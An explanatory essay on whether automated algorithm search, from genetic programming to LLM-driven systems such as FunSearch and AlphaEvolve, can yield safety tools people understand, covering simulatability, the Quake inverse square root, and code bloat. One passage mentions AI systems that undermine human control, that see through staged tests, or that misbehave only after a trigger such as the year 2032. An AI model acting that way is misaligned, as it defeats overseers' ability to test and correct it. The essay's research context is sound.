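# Can Automated Algorithm Search Produce Safety Tools That Humans Can Understand?

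## What is being searched for, and what it means to understand it

Automated algorithm search is a family of methods in which a computer writes algorithms, tests them and builds new ones from the best. The field grew out of evolutionary computation, which since the 1960s has borrowed mutation and selection from biology to solve optimisation problems. In the 1990s John Koza's work on genetic programming showed that the same operations could evolve complete programs. Since 2023 several research groups have used large language models (LLMs), trained on text and code, to write the new versions. An LLM can rewrite any part of a program in an ordinary programming language, whereas genetic programming usually builds programs from parts that experts chose in advance.

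The search loop is much the same whatever writes the changes. It starts from one or more candidate programs. Another program, the evaluator, runs each candidate on a set of test problems and computes a number, the metric, which the search uses to rank the candidates. The search keeps the highest-ranked candidates and alters or combines them to make new ones. This cycle can repeat many times. FunSearch, one of the first LLM systems of this kind, needs millions of queries to its language model, according to *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025).

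No step of the loop requires a person to read a candidate. Someone may read the winner afterwards, but the search doesn't select for readability unless the metric includes some measure of clarity. Van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025) complain in *From Performance to Understanding* that current LLM-based systems seldom give insight into why a generated algorithm performs well or which of its components are responsible.

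Some of these searches now aim to find safety tools, meaning programs or methods that people use to learn, predict or shape how an AI system behaves. One kind is the estimator, which computes an approximate value for an unknown quantity, such as a neural network's average output. People usually estimate that average by running the network on many sampled inputs. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes estimators that work from the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without running it. Another kind is the interpretability method, which tries to show what a network is computing internally. For example, a probe is a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input and predicts whether some piece of information is present there. The remaining kind is the training method, which changes the system's behaviour.

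The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI safety, opened a public contest for estimators in June 2026. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that ARC did this partly because some of its core problems now look open to hill-climbing, which means making changes and keeping those that improve a well-defined metric. LLMs are quickly getting better at hill-climbing.

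### Readable, understandable, verifiable

A program is readable when a person can follow its steps. It is understandable when a person can predict what it will do and explain why it works and where it will fail. It is verifiable when someone can check a claim about it, such as that its error never exceeds 1%, which may not require understanding the program.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers routinely called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that the definitions they did give sometimes had little in common. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, give a definition concrete enough to test: a method is interpretable when "a user can correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". The word "efficiently" matters because anyone with enough time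 can work through any program by hand. Herrmann and Pallez, who analyzed several programs produced by LLM-driven searches, adopt this definition.

The usual name for this property is simulatability, which is how well a person or a model can predict a program's output from its description. Lipton's version is strict: a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. What counts as reasonable is subjective, but human patience and memory are limited enough that the dispute covers only a few orders of magnitude. It follows that no type of program is simulatable by nature. A decision tree with ten branches is easy to follow, while a very deep one may be harder to take in than a compact neural network. (Even for trees there are two things one could count, the size of the whole tree and the length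 of the single path that a given input takes through it.)

Researchers can also measure simulatability, though they have no standard protocol. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used multiple-choice questions about what a formula would output. *ConSim* (2025) describes a setup that can use an LLM in place of a person, and scores the LLM by how often it correctly guesses the model's answer on new samples.

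Hase and Bansal (2020) ran the most careful test with people in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They showed students 16 examples of a model's predictions and asked them to predict its output on new inputs, then showed them the same examples with explanations and tested them again. In the forward version, students predicted the model's output for a new input. In the counterfactual version, they saw an input and the model's output for it, then predicted the output for a slightly changed version of that input.

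Most of the five explanation methods barely helped. LIME, which approximates the model near a given input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on tabular data by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. Another method, which points to similar known cases, added between 9 and 10 points on the counterfactual test. No other effect was statistically significant, whether the results were broken down by type of data or by type of test. With 32 students, the study could easily have missed small gains. But the students' ratings of an explanation also did not predict how much it helped them, which is a reason to distrust unsupported reports, even from experts, that a program makes sense to them.

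*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), a proposed mathematical framework for interpretable machine learning, separates a model's formal properties from the claim that a human can predict its behaviour on unseen inputs. An analyst can check the formal properties without consulting users, but testing the claim about prediction requires a user study.

### An example: the fast inverse square root

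A short piece of code from the 1990s shows how far apart the three properties can lie. Programs that draw three-dimensional scenes constantly need the value of 1/√x, for instance to rescale the arrows that represent directions of light. Square roots and divisions were slow on the computers of the time. The 1999 video game Quake III Arena got around both with a function of a few lines. With its variables renamed and its steps slightly condensed, it looks like this in the programming language C:

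```
float inverse_root(float x) {
    int bits = *(int*)&x;                  // treat the stored bits as a whole number
    bits = 0x5f3759df - (bits >> 1);       // a constant, minus half of that number
    float y = *(float*)&bits;              // turn the bits back into a decimal
    return y * (1.5f - 0.5f * x * y * y);  // correct the guess once
}
```

A reader who knows some C can follow every step. The function treats the 32 bits that store x as a whole number. It halves that number by shifting the bits one place to the right, then subtracts the result from 0x5f3759df, or 1,597,463,007. Treating the resulting bits as a decimal again gives y, a first guess at the answer. The last line improves the guess with one step of Newton's method, which here replaces y with ½y(3 − xy²). For x = 16, the true answer is 0.25. The first guess is 0.24155, 3.4% too low, and the correction brings it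 to 0.24958, 0.17% too low.

These lines don't show why subtracting from that particular constant should produce anything like a square root, and the programmers' comment in the game's source code doesn't explain it either. In *Fast Inverse Square Root* (February 2003), Lomont described finding the function on a programming forum and testing it before knowing how it worked. It ran about four times as fast as the direct calculation, and its maximum relative error over all floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store decimals, was about 0.175%. The 32-bit format has only about two billion positive numbers, so a PC can test every one. Lomont now had readable code and a firm, checked bound on its error, but the only explanation that turned up online was wrong, though close.

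The true explanation begins with how a computer stores x. It writes the number as (1 + m)·2^e, with m between 0 and 1, and packs e and m side by side into the 32 bits. As a whole number, those bits are worth

$$I_x = 2^{23}(e + 127 + m).$$

The logarithm of x to base 2 is e + log₂(1 + m), and on this range log₂(1 + m) is close to m + σ, where σ is a small constant that one can tune. So the whole number is already a rough logarithm of x, stretched and shifted:

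$$I_x \approx 2^{23}(\log_2 x + 127 - \sigma).$$

Taking an inverse square root means multiplying the logarithm by −½. Algorithmica's *Fast Inverse Square Root*, an online tutorial, applies the approximation to both x and the answer y and arrives at

$$I_y \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\cdot 2^{23}(127 - \sigma) - \tfrac{1}{2} I_x,$$

which is the puzzling line of code. The constant is the first term, with σ at about 0.045.

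This settles the form of the constant but not its last few digits. Lomont calculated the value that makes the first guess as accurate as possible, put it into the code, and found that the final result got slightly worse. So Lomont tested, one by one, the constants on either side of the original and kept the one with the smallest error after the correction. This was a small search loop in which the candidates were constants and the evaluator was the test over all floating-point numbers.

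| Constant | Origin | Maximum error of the first guess | Maximum error after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x5f3759df | Quake III Arena | 3.43756% | 0.175228% |
| 0x5f37642f | Lomont's calculation | 3.42128% | 0.177585% |
| 0x5f375a86 | Lomont's numerical search | 3.43652% | 0.175124% |

Lomont's note ends with the open question of why the best first guess does not give the best final answer. Thirteen years later Moroz, Walczyk and colleagues (2016), in *Fast calculation of inverse square root with the use of magic constant*, derived the constant that the search had found, and their formula for the error contains the answer. If the first guess has relative error δ, the correction leaves an error of

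$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2(3 + \delta).$$

Because the formula squares δ, one step reduces an error of 3.4% to less than 0.18%. But the factor 3 + δ is slightly larger when the guess is too high than when it is too low. With Lomont's calculated constant, the largest overestimate and underestimate are both 3.42%, and the correction turns them into errors of 0.1776% and 0.1736%, respectively. A slightly smaller constant makes the two corrected errors equal.

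The formula also led to a better algorithm. Its value is never positive, so the corrected answer is never too high, apart from rounding. *Improving the accuracy of the fast inverse square root algorithm* (Walczyk, Moroz and Cieśliński, 2018) therefore shifts the answer slightly upwards. By its analysis, this halves the maximum error after one step with about the same amount of computation. Scientific American's *The mathematical mystery inside the legendary ’90s shooter Quake 3* says it remains unclear how the original author chose 0x5f3759df, though Moroz and colleagues write that it was a guess.

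The code stayed the same through all of this. It was simulatable in Lipton's sense from the start, since a patient person could do the arithmetic on paper. Someone who had never seen the code, but knew what it was for, could predict its output to within 0.2% by working out 1/√x. Neither person could have said what constant to use for 64-bit numbers, but Lomont could, because the derivation carries over to other formats. This is why the definition of "understandable" above requires knowing why the program works and where it will fail, as well as predicting its output correctly.

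### Why the question is sharper for safety tools

Lomont could check the function thoroughly because a slower, trusted routine gives the true value of 1/√x for every input. People want safety tools for cases where nobody can look up the answer. ARC ultimately wants to answer questions such as whether there are unusual situations in which a highly intelligent system would undermine human control. ARC thinks that running the system on a huge number of inputs may not settle this, because the system may not be fooled by situations that researchers stage to tempt it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) adds that some failures are too rare for random sampling to detect but can become much more likely when the inputs change. For example, a model might behave normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A search loop needs a metric, though, which in practice means scoring candidates on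 cases where someone does know the answer, such as small networks whose average output researchers can estimate precisely with enough sampling. The winning tool's score is good evidence of how it will perform on similar cases. Whether it will also work on a system that may be hiding something depends on what made it accurate, which can't be determined from the score alone. Lipton traced the general demand for interpretability to this kind of gap between performance on a test set and the consequences of error in real use.

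## Why evolved programs grow: bloat in genetic programming

In genetic programming, it can be surprisingly hard to find the parts of a winning program that make it accurate, because much of its code may have no effect. Researchers began to notice such code in the early 1990s, and they still disagree about what causes it.

### Trees, crossover and introns

Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree. The branching points hold functions such as + and ×, and the leaves hold inputs and constants. This tree has 11 nodes and computes x² + (y − y)(x + 3):

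```
              +
           /     \
         ×         ×
        / \      /   \
       x   x    −     +
               / \   / \
              y   y x   3
```

A run begins with a population of random trees, often 500 or more. The evaluator runs each tree on the test cases and computes its fitness, the field's term for the metric. The search then picks parents at random, with better odds for fitter trees. Under fitness-proportional selection, a tree with twice the fitness has twice the chance of becoming a parent. Under tournament selection, the search draws a few trees at random and takes the fittest, so only their fitness ranking affects the choice.

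Most children come from subtree crossover, which copies one parent and replaces a random subtree with a random subtree from another parent. A smaller share comes from mutation, which replaces a random subtree with newly generated random code. The children form the next population and the cycle repeats, typically for 10 to 50 generations. A child can be larger or smaller than either parent, and the basic procedure favours neither outcome.

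After some generations, the average size of the program trees often starts to climb quickly while fitness hardly changes, which is called bloat. Growth alone isn't bloat, since the first random trees are small and may need more nodes to fit the test cases. Bloated trees take longer to run, and a person may be unable to read them.

Much of the extra code consists of introns, parts that can be removed without changing the output. In the tree above, y − y is always zero, so the whole program computes x × x. The right-hand branch and the + that joins it on make up eight of the 11 nodes, and all eight could be removed. Crossover could also replace the subtree x + 3 with any expression that yields an ordinary number, and the output would stay the same. Replacing one of the y's, however, would usually change the output.

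### Five explanations

An early explanation was hitchhiking, in which crossover often copies a useless subtree along with the useful one next to it. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, credit Walter Tackett with showing this in tree-based genetic programming in 1994. Tackett also found that average growth was proportional to selection pressure (how strongly the search favours fitter trees), and that bloat did not occur when the search ignored fitness. So crossover by itself does not make programs grow. That result fits all five explanations equally well, including hitchhiking, because they all need selection.

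According to the replication accuracy theory, introns protect a program's children from harmful changes. Several studies that Banzhaf and Bakurov review found that crossover and mutation are more likely to lower a program's fitness than to raise it. A fit tree therefore does well if its children behave as it does. Suppose crossover is equally likely to cut the tree above at any node. Three of the 11 nodes lie in x + 3, where a cut is harmless whatever code is inserted, so 27% of cuts are safe. If that subtree grew from three nodes to 13, the share would be 13 out of 21, or 62%. The larger tree computes the same thing and scores no better itself, but fewer of its children are broken.

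This theory predicts more growth when the changes are more destructive. Banzhaf and Bakurov compared runs with 80% crossover and 20% mutation to runs with these rates reversed. They had expected more bloat with more crossover, but the trees grew larger with more mutation. They explain this by arguing that mutation was more destructive than crossover on these problems, and that the trees grew as protection against it. But mutation may also have increased tree size directly, if the newly generated subtrees were larger, on average, than the ones they replaced. The experiment doesn't separate these two causes.

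The removal bias theory also starts from introns, but explains growth by the size of the pieces that crossover swaps. Suppose two copies of the 11-node tree cross. Its subtrees average three nodes, so crossover removes three nodes and inserts three on average. But the cuts that are sure to be harmless all fall inside x + 3, where the removed piece has one or three nodes, or 1⅔ on average. The inserted piece still averages three, so children that keep their parent's fitness in this way are 1⅓ nodes larger on average, and selection favours these children.

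If removal bias causes bloat, growth should slow when crossover has to insert pieces of about the same size as those it removes. Size-fair crossover, a standard remedy for bloat, does this. But a ban on large insertions would limit growth whatever the cause, so its success is weak evidence for removal bias. Banzhaf and Bakurov's results also suggest that introns account for only part of the growth. When they stripped the introns out of copies of the trees, the remaining code still grew over the run, though much more slowly. Some of that growth may have improved fitness.

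Another explanation, from William Langdon and Riccardo Poli, does not depend on introns. There are far more long programs than short ones. With four arithmetic functions and two inputs, there are 16 possible trees of three nodes, 5,120 of seven nodes and about 2.75 million of 11 nodes. Beyond a certain length, the share of programs with any given fitness hardly changes, so the number of programs with that fitness rises about as fast as the total. A search that has stopped finding improvements moves among equally good programs, most of which are long. This explanation predicts that programs will grow mainly when progress stalls. The counting is sound, and proofs show that these shares level off for several simple kinds of program. It is less clear that a search that changes programs one piece at a time will sample long ones in proportion to their number.

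The crossover bias theory, which Stephen Dignum and Poli put forward in 2007, explains bloat by the spread of program sizes. Repeated crossover doesn't change the average size, but it produces many very small trees and a few large ones. For example, four trees might have 1, 3, 7 and 21 nodes, an average of eight. A single node can rarely solve a real problem, so selection discards it, and the average of the remaining three is 10.3. Crossover then produces more tiny trees, and the cycle repeats. Banzhaf and Bakurov report that experiments supported the predicted distribution of sizes, and that bloat was more acute when crossover had time to spread the sizes out before selection began. This prediction is more specific than those of the other theories. However, the theory depends on subtree crossover, so it can't explain growth in systems that only use mutation.

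The five mechanisms can operate together, which makes it hard to rule out any of them by experiment. Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, found no consensus on why bloat occurs. Researchers can still predict exactly how fast programs will grow without settling the cause.

### The size equation

Take a population of N programs, where program i has size sᵢ and fitness fᵢ, and write a bar over a symbol for the population average. Under fitness-proportional selection, program i has probability fᵢ/(N f̄) of being the next parent. The expected size of a parent is therefore

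$$\sum_i s_i\,\frac{f_i}{N\bar f}=\frac{\overline{sf}}{\bar f}.$$

Crossover that takes out as much as it puts in, on average, leaves this figure unchanged, so it is also the expected average size of the next generation. Subtracting the present average gives the expected growth:

$$E[\Delta\bar s]=\frac{\overline{sf}-\bar s\,\bar f}{\bar f}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,f)}{\bar f}.$$

The covariance between program size and fitness, Cov(s, f), is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter. *Parsimony pressure made easy* (Poli and McPhee, 2014) relates its size equation to Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology about how selection changes the average of any trait.

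Suppose four programs have sizes 5, 7, 9 and 11 and fitness values 10, 11, 11 and 12. The average size is 8 and the average fitness is 11. The sizes differ from their average by −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the fitness values differ from theirs by −1, 0, 0 and 1. The covariance is the average product of these paired differences, (3 + 0 + 0 + 3)/4 = 1.5. Dividing it by the average fitness gives an expected growth of 1.5/11, or about 0.14 nodes per generation.

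Every explanation of bloat has to be consistent with this. If all programs had the same fitness, the covariance would be zero and we would expect no growth, however many long programs there were to find. Langdon and Poli's argument therefore also requires that short programs have children worse than themselves more often than long ones do, so that the short members of the population are less fit on average. The protection theory likewise depends on small trees producing broken children, which lower the average fitness of small programs in the next round.

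The equation also assumes that the changes themselves leave program size the same on average. If they tend to add code instead, as changes written by a language model might, they cause additional growth that the covariance does not measure.

Poli and McPhee use the equation to work out how large a penalty would stop the growth. Parsimony pressure of the simplest kind subtracts a multiple of a program's size from its fitness, so that selection acts on f − cs instead of f. The covariance of size with this new fitness is Cov(s, f) − c Var(s), where Var(s) is the variance of the sizes. It is zero when

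$$c=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

In the example the variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, so c = 1.5/5 = 0.3.

| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Fitness after penalty | Chance of selection after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 22.7% | 8.5 | 24.7% |
| 7 | 11 | 25.0% | 8.9 | 25.9% |
| 9 | 11 | 25.0% | 8.3 | 24.1% |
| 11 | 12 | 27.3% | 8.7 | 25.3% |

Weighting each size by its new chance of selection gives (5 × 8.5 + 7 × 8.9 + 9 × 8.3 + 11 × 8.7)/34.4 = 8, so the expected size does not change. But the penalty also gives the seven-node program the best chance of becoming a parent, ahead of the program that scored highest.

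Choosing c by hand is difficult. With c = 0.1 the same population would still grow, by about 0.10 nodes per generation, while with c = 1 it would shrink by 1.17. A penalty that is far too large drives the search towards tiny programs that solve nothing. The right value also changes as the population does, so Poli and McPhee recalculate it during the run. The same algebra can steer the average towards a chosen size. If the next generation should differ from the present one by d nodes on average, the coefficient is

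$$c=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,f)-d\,\bar f}{\mathrm{Var}(s)-d\,\bar s}.$$

In the example, shrinking the average size by 0.1 nodes requires a c of about 0.45. Poli and McPhee tightly controlled the average size in their experiments, even when they made the target rise in some phases of a run and fall in others.

This nearly solves the computational problem of bloat. It helps human readers less, because the penalty is the same for an essential node as for one inside an intron. A population can stay at 150 nodes per tree and still consist largely of introns.

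### Other ways to keep programs small

The oldest way to control bloat is a hard limit on size or depth. In Koza's version, the search replaces any child that exceeds the limit with a parent. Parents close to the limit have many oversized children, so the search keeps copying those parents unchanged, and the population fills up with trees that almost reach the limit. Giving oversized children a fitness of zero avoids this problem. A limit on depth tends to produce bushy trees, and a limit on the number of nodes produces long, thin ones. Setting the limit takes some guesswork. The rule of thumb that Dabhi and Chaudhary describe is to estimate the size of the smallest tree that could solve the problem and add 50% to 200%.

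One could instead simplify the trees during the run, but Dabhi and Chaudhary report that this can make the population converge before it has found a good solution. One would expect this if introns do protect programs from harmful changes, although losing variety in the population could have the same effect.

Lexicographic parsimony pressure uses size only to break ties, so the smaller of two equally fit programs wins. It never sacrifices fitness for size and has no coefficient to set. But when fitness is a decimal number, such as the error of a formula on a set of measurements, exact ties can be rare. Bucketing solves this by grouping programs of similar fitness and treating all programs in a group as tied. Pareto parsimony pressure treats fitness and size as separate goals and discards a program only if another is better on one goal and at least as good on the other. This leaves a range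 of programs, from small and rough to large and accurate, that a person can choose from afterwards.

The Tarpeian method gives a very low fitness to a random share of the programs that are larger than average. The search doesn't need to run these programs, so the method saves time as well as space, but it may discard an excellent program without testing it. In operator equalisation, the user specifies how many programs of each size the population should contain, and the search accepts or rejects each new program with a probability that depends on its length.

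*Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming* (Naik and Dabhi, 2013) compares the Tarpeian method with two kinds of bucketing and with double tournament, which holds one contest on fitness and another on size. Naik and Dabhi used six problems in which the search had to recover a known formula, with 1,000 trees, 50 generations and 40 runs per method. The table gives results for three of the formulas. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect fit, and the ranges cover the settings reported for each method.

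| Method | x⁴ + x³ + x² + x | x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² | Formula with five inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarpeian, discarding half of the larger trees | 13.7 nodes, score 0.121 | 25.3 nodes, score 0.022 | 13.7 nodes, score 0.047 |
| Double tournament | 17.1–18.7 nodes, score 0.140–0.152 | 36.3–39.4 nodes, score 0.083–0.091 | 29.0–31.6 nodes, score 0.048 |
| Bucketing by ratio | 17.1–19.9 nodes, score 0.134–0.150 | 34.6–41.0 nodes, score 0.081–0.109 | 33.8–39.2 nodes, score 0.048–0.049 |
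| Bucketing into equal groups | 17.4–19.3 nodes, score 0.140–0.160 | 36.0–40.8 nodes, score 0.081–0.087 | 33.0–35.4 nodes, score 0.049 |

The Tarpeian trees were the smallest on all three formulas, and they also fitted worst. On the formula with five inputs, the tradeoff looks worthwhile, since the trees were less than half the size and scored only slightly lower. On the sixth-degree formula, the score fell by about three quarters. For a cubic with constants, discarding 40% of the larger trees reduced the average only from 91.9 nodes to 88.1. The Tarpeian results for another formula are unusable because four of the five entries match those for the first column's formula digit for digit, which must be a copying error.

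In *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming*, Luke and Panait (2006) ran a broader comparison, testing nine methods on four problems. They combined each method with a depth limit because they had found that a depth limit and a size penalty together generally worked better than either alone. The best method depended partly on the problem, as Naik and Dabhi also found.

Mathematical results on running time exist only for much simpler searches. *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* (Lissovoi and Oliveto, 2019) reviews them, mostly for an algorithm called the (1+1) GP. This algorithm keeps a single tree, makes one or more small random changes, and accepts the new tree if it is at least as good. Each change inserts a function and a leaf, deletes a leaf and its parent function, or substitutes one node for another. Insertion adds two nodes, deletion removes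 two, and both are equally likely, so the changes don't alter a tree's size on average if it is large enough to lose two nodes.

A tie-break on size doesn't always remove introns from such a tree step by step, even though it accepts harmless deletions and rejects harmless insertions. In y + (x − x), for example, deleting either x leaves a program that computes y + x or y − x (depending on how one treats the minus sign) instead of y.

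The deletion rule above replaces the minus sign with the remaining x, which gives y + x. The search has to delete both x's in one step to reach y, so a version that makes only one change at a time cannot remove the intron.

The proofs also show a limit that keeping programs short doesn't remove. The (1+1) GP can efficiently evolve a program that checks whether n inputs are all true, but not one that computes their parity (whether the number of true inputs is odd). A program that ignores at least one input is right on exactly half of all cases, because flipping that input changes the right answer but not the program's answer. All such programs therefore have the same score, so the score can't guide the search toward a solution.

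Reducing bloat also doesn't guarantee that evolved programs will work on new data. Dabhi and Chaudhary cite evidence that bloat and overfitting (fitting the noise in the training data) are independent, so reducing either one may not reduce the other.

### How much of an evolved tree does any work

A person can let the search run and remove introns afterwards instead of preventing them. Banzhaf and Bakurov describe this with two terms from biology. The genotype is the whole tree that crossover and mutation act on, and the phenotype is the part that determines the output.

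Their method finds the phenotype by comparing the outputs of subtrees. It runs the tree on the training data and records each subtree's output for every row. Where two subtrees give the same outputs, to five decimal places, it replaces the larger with the smaller, starting with the largest subtree that has a match. In the 11-node tree at the start of this section, the whole tree gives the same outputs as x × x, so the method would cut it to three nodes in a single step. The method needs no rules of algebra, and it can find matches between distant branches. However, it can only reuse subtrees that the tree already contains, so an even shorter equivalent may exist.

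Banzhaf and Bakurov also tried a looser version, which treats two subtrees as equal if their outputs are merely close. For each tree, they measured the distance between the outputs of every pair of subtrees and set the cutoff at the 2.5th, 5th, 10th or 20th percentile of those distances. They tested both versions on five real datasets, including house prices, the heating needs of buildings and the strength of concrete. Each population had 100 trees and evolved for 100 generations with no limit on tree depth, and they repeated every experiment 30 times.

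The exact phenotypes were two to three times smaller than the full trees on average, so between half and two thirds of the nodes in an average tree could be removed without changing its output on the training data. The approximate phenotypes were 10 to 20 times smaller, but this figure overstates the amount of useless code, because the approximation also removed the details responsible for evolution's gains. When Banzhaf and Bakurov simplified the best tree of each generation this way, the coarser versions showed almost no improvement over the whole run. For one of the best trees for the concrete slump data, the exact method removed a branch that the program multiplied by zero, while the coarser approximations left a single node, which is of little use as a model.

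The average tree in the population behaved differently, and its fitness improved under approximation. However, a person would read the best tree, so the result for the best trees is the relevant one. It suggests that removing introns is a safe first step for a reader, but that the remaining working code may still be complicated. Banzhaf and Bakurov argue that phenotypes are much easier to interpret, but they didn't test this by asking people to predict what the smaller trees would output.

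Even the exact version guarantees the same output only on the rows in the training data. If an input z equals 1 in every one of those rows, the method will replace y × z with y, and the simplified program will be wrong once z changes. Someone who simplifies a safety tool this way could delete the part that responds to a rare input, and the error would not show up on the training data.

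## Do programs written by language models grow in the same way?

Programs written by LLMs also tend to grow during a search, but less reliably than evolved trees do. In one study, a search without length control ended with a 222-line program, while searches with length control typically found programs of about 41 lines with the same score. In another study, programs for coding contests stayed about the same length. Growth seems to depend on what the prompt asks for, which candidates the search keeps and how long the starting program is.

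### From FunSearch to autoresearch

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in December 2023. The user supplies an evaluator and a short program in which FunSearch can change one function, such as the rule that chooses a bin for the next item in a packing problem. To build a prompt, FunSearch takes two earlier versions of that function from its population, puts the better one last, numbers them 0 and 1, and adds the opening line of a version 2. The LLM continues the pattern by writing a whole new function. The evaluator runs and scores the function, and FunSearch stores it with its score unless it crashed or ran out of time.

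FunSearch divides its population of programs into several islands, which evolve separately. From time to time it empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a good program from a surviving island. When it picks programs for a prompt, it favours those with high scores. Among programs with identical scores on the test inputs, it favours shorter ones, so FunSearch already had a mild form of parsimony pressure.

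AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, is more general than FunSearch. The user marks the parts of a program that may change. The prompt contains a task description, several earlier programs with their scores, and other output from the evaluator. The LLM usually returns a diff, which lists the passages to replace and their replacements. This makes it practical to evolve files of several hundred lines, whereas FunSearch evolved functions of 10 to 20 lines.

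*Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes using OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, to search for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. Each prompt contained the highest-scoring program so far, background on the algebra of these codes and feedback from the evaluator. The LLM replied with a diff, which typically adjusted an exponent, added a branch with a new strategy or rearranged the control flow. Four to six islands exchanged programs every 12 to 25 iterations. An archive kept programs that did well in different ways, to keep the search from settling on one narrow solution.

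UC Berkeley's *AI-Driven Research at Berkeley* reports that the university's researchers used these searches on ten problems in computer systems, and that most of the solutions took under eight hours and less than $30 to find.

Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) uses an LLM agent that can edit files and run commands, and it doesn't keep a population of programs. According to *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026), the agent works unattended overnight, repeatedly changing the code that trains a language model, running an experiment of fixed length, keeping or discarding the change, and recording the result.

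*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) includes a prompt in the same style. The agent may edit train.py but not prepare.py. It saves each edit as a new version, runs the experiment and logs the score. It keeps the version if the score improved, and goes back to the previous one if the score got worse or the program crashed. The agent also gathers much of its own context by reading the code and writing notes on each attempt.

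This resembles the (1+1) GP, which also keeps a single program, except that the agent can read the program before changing it. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) notes that comparing each result with the current champion forces a greedy search, and that this affects which ideas the agent later tries.

### What a language model adds to random mutation

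Subtree mutation inserts code without regard to its meaning. An LLM has learned from existing code, so its changes often introduce techniques that programmers already know. In *Combinatorial Optimization for All*, Chacón Sartori and Blum (2025) asked five LLMs to improve ten standard algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

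One of the LLMs, DeepSeek-R1, improved a genetic algorithm by filling a fifth of its starting population with routes that always go to the nearest unvisited city. R1 had been prompted to name each technique in comments, and it also called the new function `nearest_neighbor_seed`. Unlike a randomly assembled subtree, "nearest neighbour" is something a reader can look up. However, Chacón Sartori and Blum note that LLMs can't identify exactly where their techniques come from.

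The evaluator ignores comments, so selection doesn't favour accurate comments over wrong ones. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) shows an edit to a program that spreads points out inside a triangle. The old version restarted its search 35 times, with the comment "increased restarts to escape local minima". The new version restarted it 25 times, with the comment "balanced restarts and run length". In both versions, the comment on the cooling rate mentioned "slightly slower cooling".

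These comments explain edits, so someone who sees only the final program can't tell what the cooling is slower than. Unlike an intron in a tree, a comment can influence what later programs compute, because the LLM may read it before making the next change.

### How much the code grows

Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four search systems and five LLMs. Six of the 16 tasks came from mathematics and ten from programming contests. The contest runs started from much longer programs than the mathematics runs.

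In the median mathematics run, the best program ended with 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numeric constants. In the contest runs, both ratios were close to 1. The growth in mathematics may not have been bloat, because the scores also improved and a short starting program may need more code, as the first random trees in genetic programming do.

The runs may also have been too short for bloat to develop. In the median mathematics run, six edits separated the starting program from the winner, because most of the search went into branches that died out. Six edits that together multiply the length by 1.33 add about 5% each on average. Genetic programming usually runs for more than six generations, so the code has more chances to grow.

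Some contest programs overfit even though their length stayed constant. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 contest runs on hidden tests and found that nine had improved on the public tests but worsened on the hidden ones. This fits the evidence Dabhi and Chaudhary cite that bloat and overfitting are independent.

Much of the editing brought back deleted code. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched a line that the same lineage had deleted, typically five iterations before. In one run, for example, a cooling rate changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and changed back within five iterations, and then the 0.99992 value disappeared and returned again.

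Pelleriti and colleagues describe these lines as byte-identical to the deleted ones, but according to their appendix, the 30% also includes lines in which only the numbers differ, and changes to comments or spacing. The share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Some rise is expected, because the list of deleted lines can only get longer. This repetition wastes effort, but it does not itself make programs longer.

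van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues (2025), in *Code Evolution Graphs*, found a steadier increase. They studied LLaMEA, a system that keeps one parent and makes one child at a time, a variant that also tunes constants automatically, and a third system called Evolution of Heuristics. They counted the tokens (the words and symbols of the code) in each generated program. The counts rose consistently in the LLaMEA systems, especially with GPT-4o. The evidence consists mostly of graphs of a few runs each, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge.

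More complex programs tended to score better on two of the three tasks, numerical optimisation and bin packing. But these correlations combine programs from different stages of a run, so if later programs are both longer and better, length and score will be correlated even if the extra code does nothing. On the third task, the travelling salesman problem, the code also grew more complex over time, but simpler programs tended to score better.

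The clearest evidence of bloat comes from *LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), in which LLMs wrote selection operators, the rules by which genetic programming picks parents. The evaluator ran genetic programming with each operator on four datasets and scored the operator by the average fit of the resulting formulas, where 1 is a perfect fit. Each run of the operator search had 20 generations of 20 operators.

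Zhang and colleagues removed parts of their system one after another, including the length control and some advice in the prompt about what makes a good operator. The table shows the pairs of settings that differ only in the length control. The figures are medians of three runs, except where marked.

| LLM | Advice in the prompt | With length control | Without length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 43 lines, score 0.84 | 80 lines, score 0.84 |
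| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 41 lines, score 0.75 | 222 lines, score 0.75 (one run) |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 50 lines, score 0.85 | 124 lines, score 0.85 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 36 lines, score 0.81 | 211 lines, score 0.80 |

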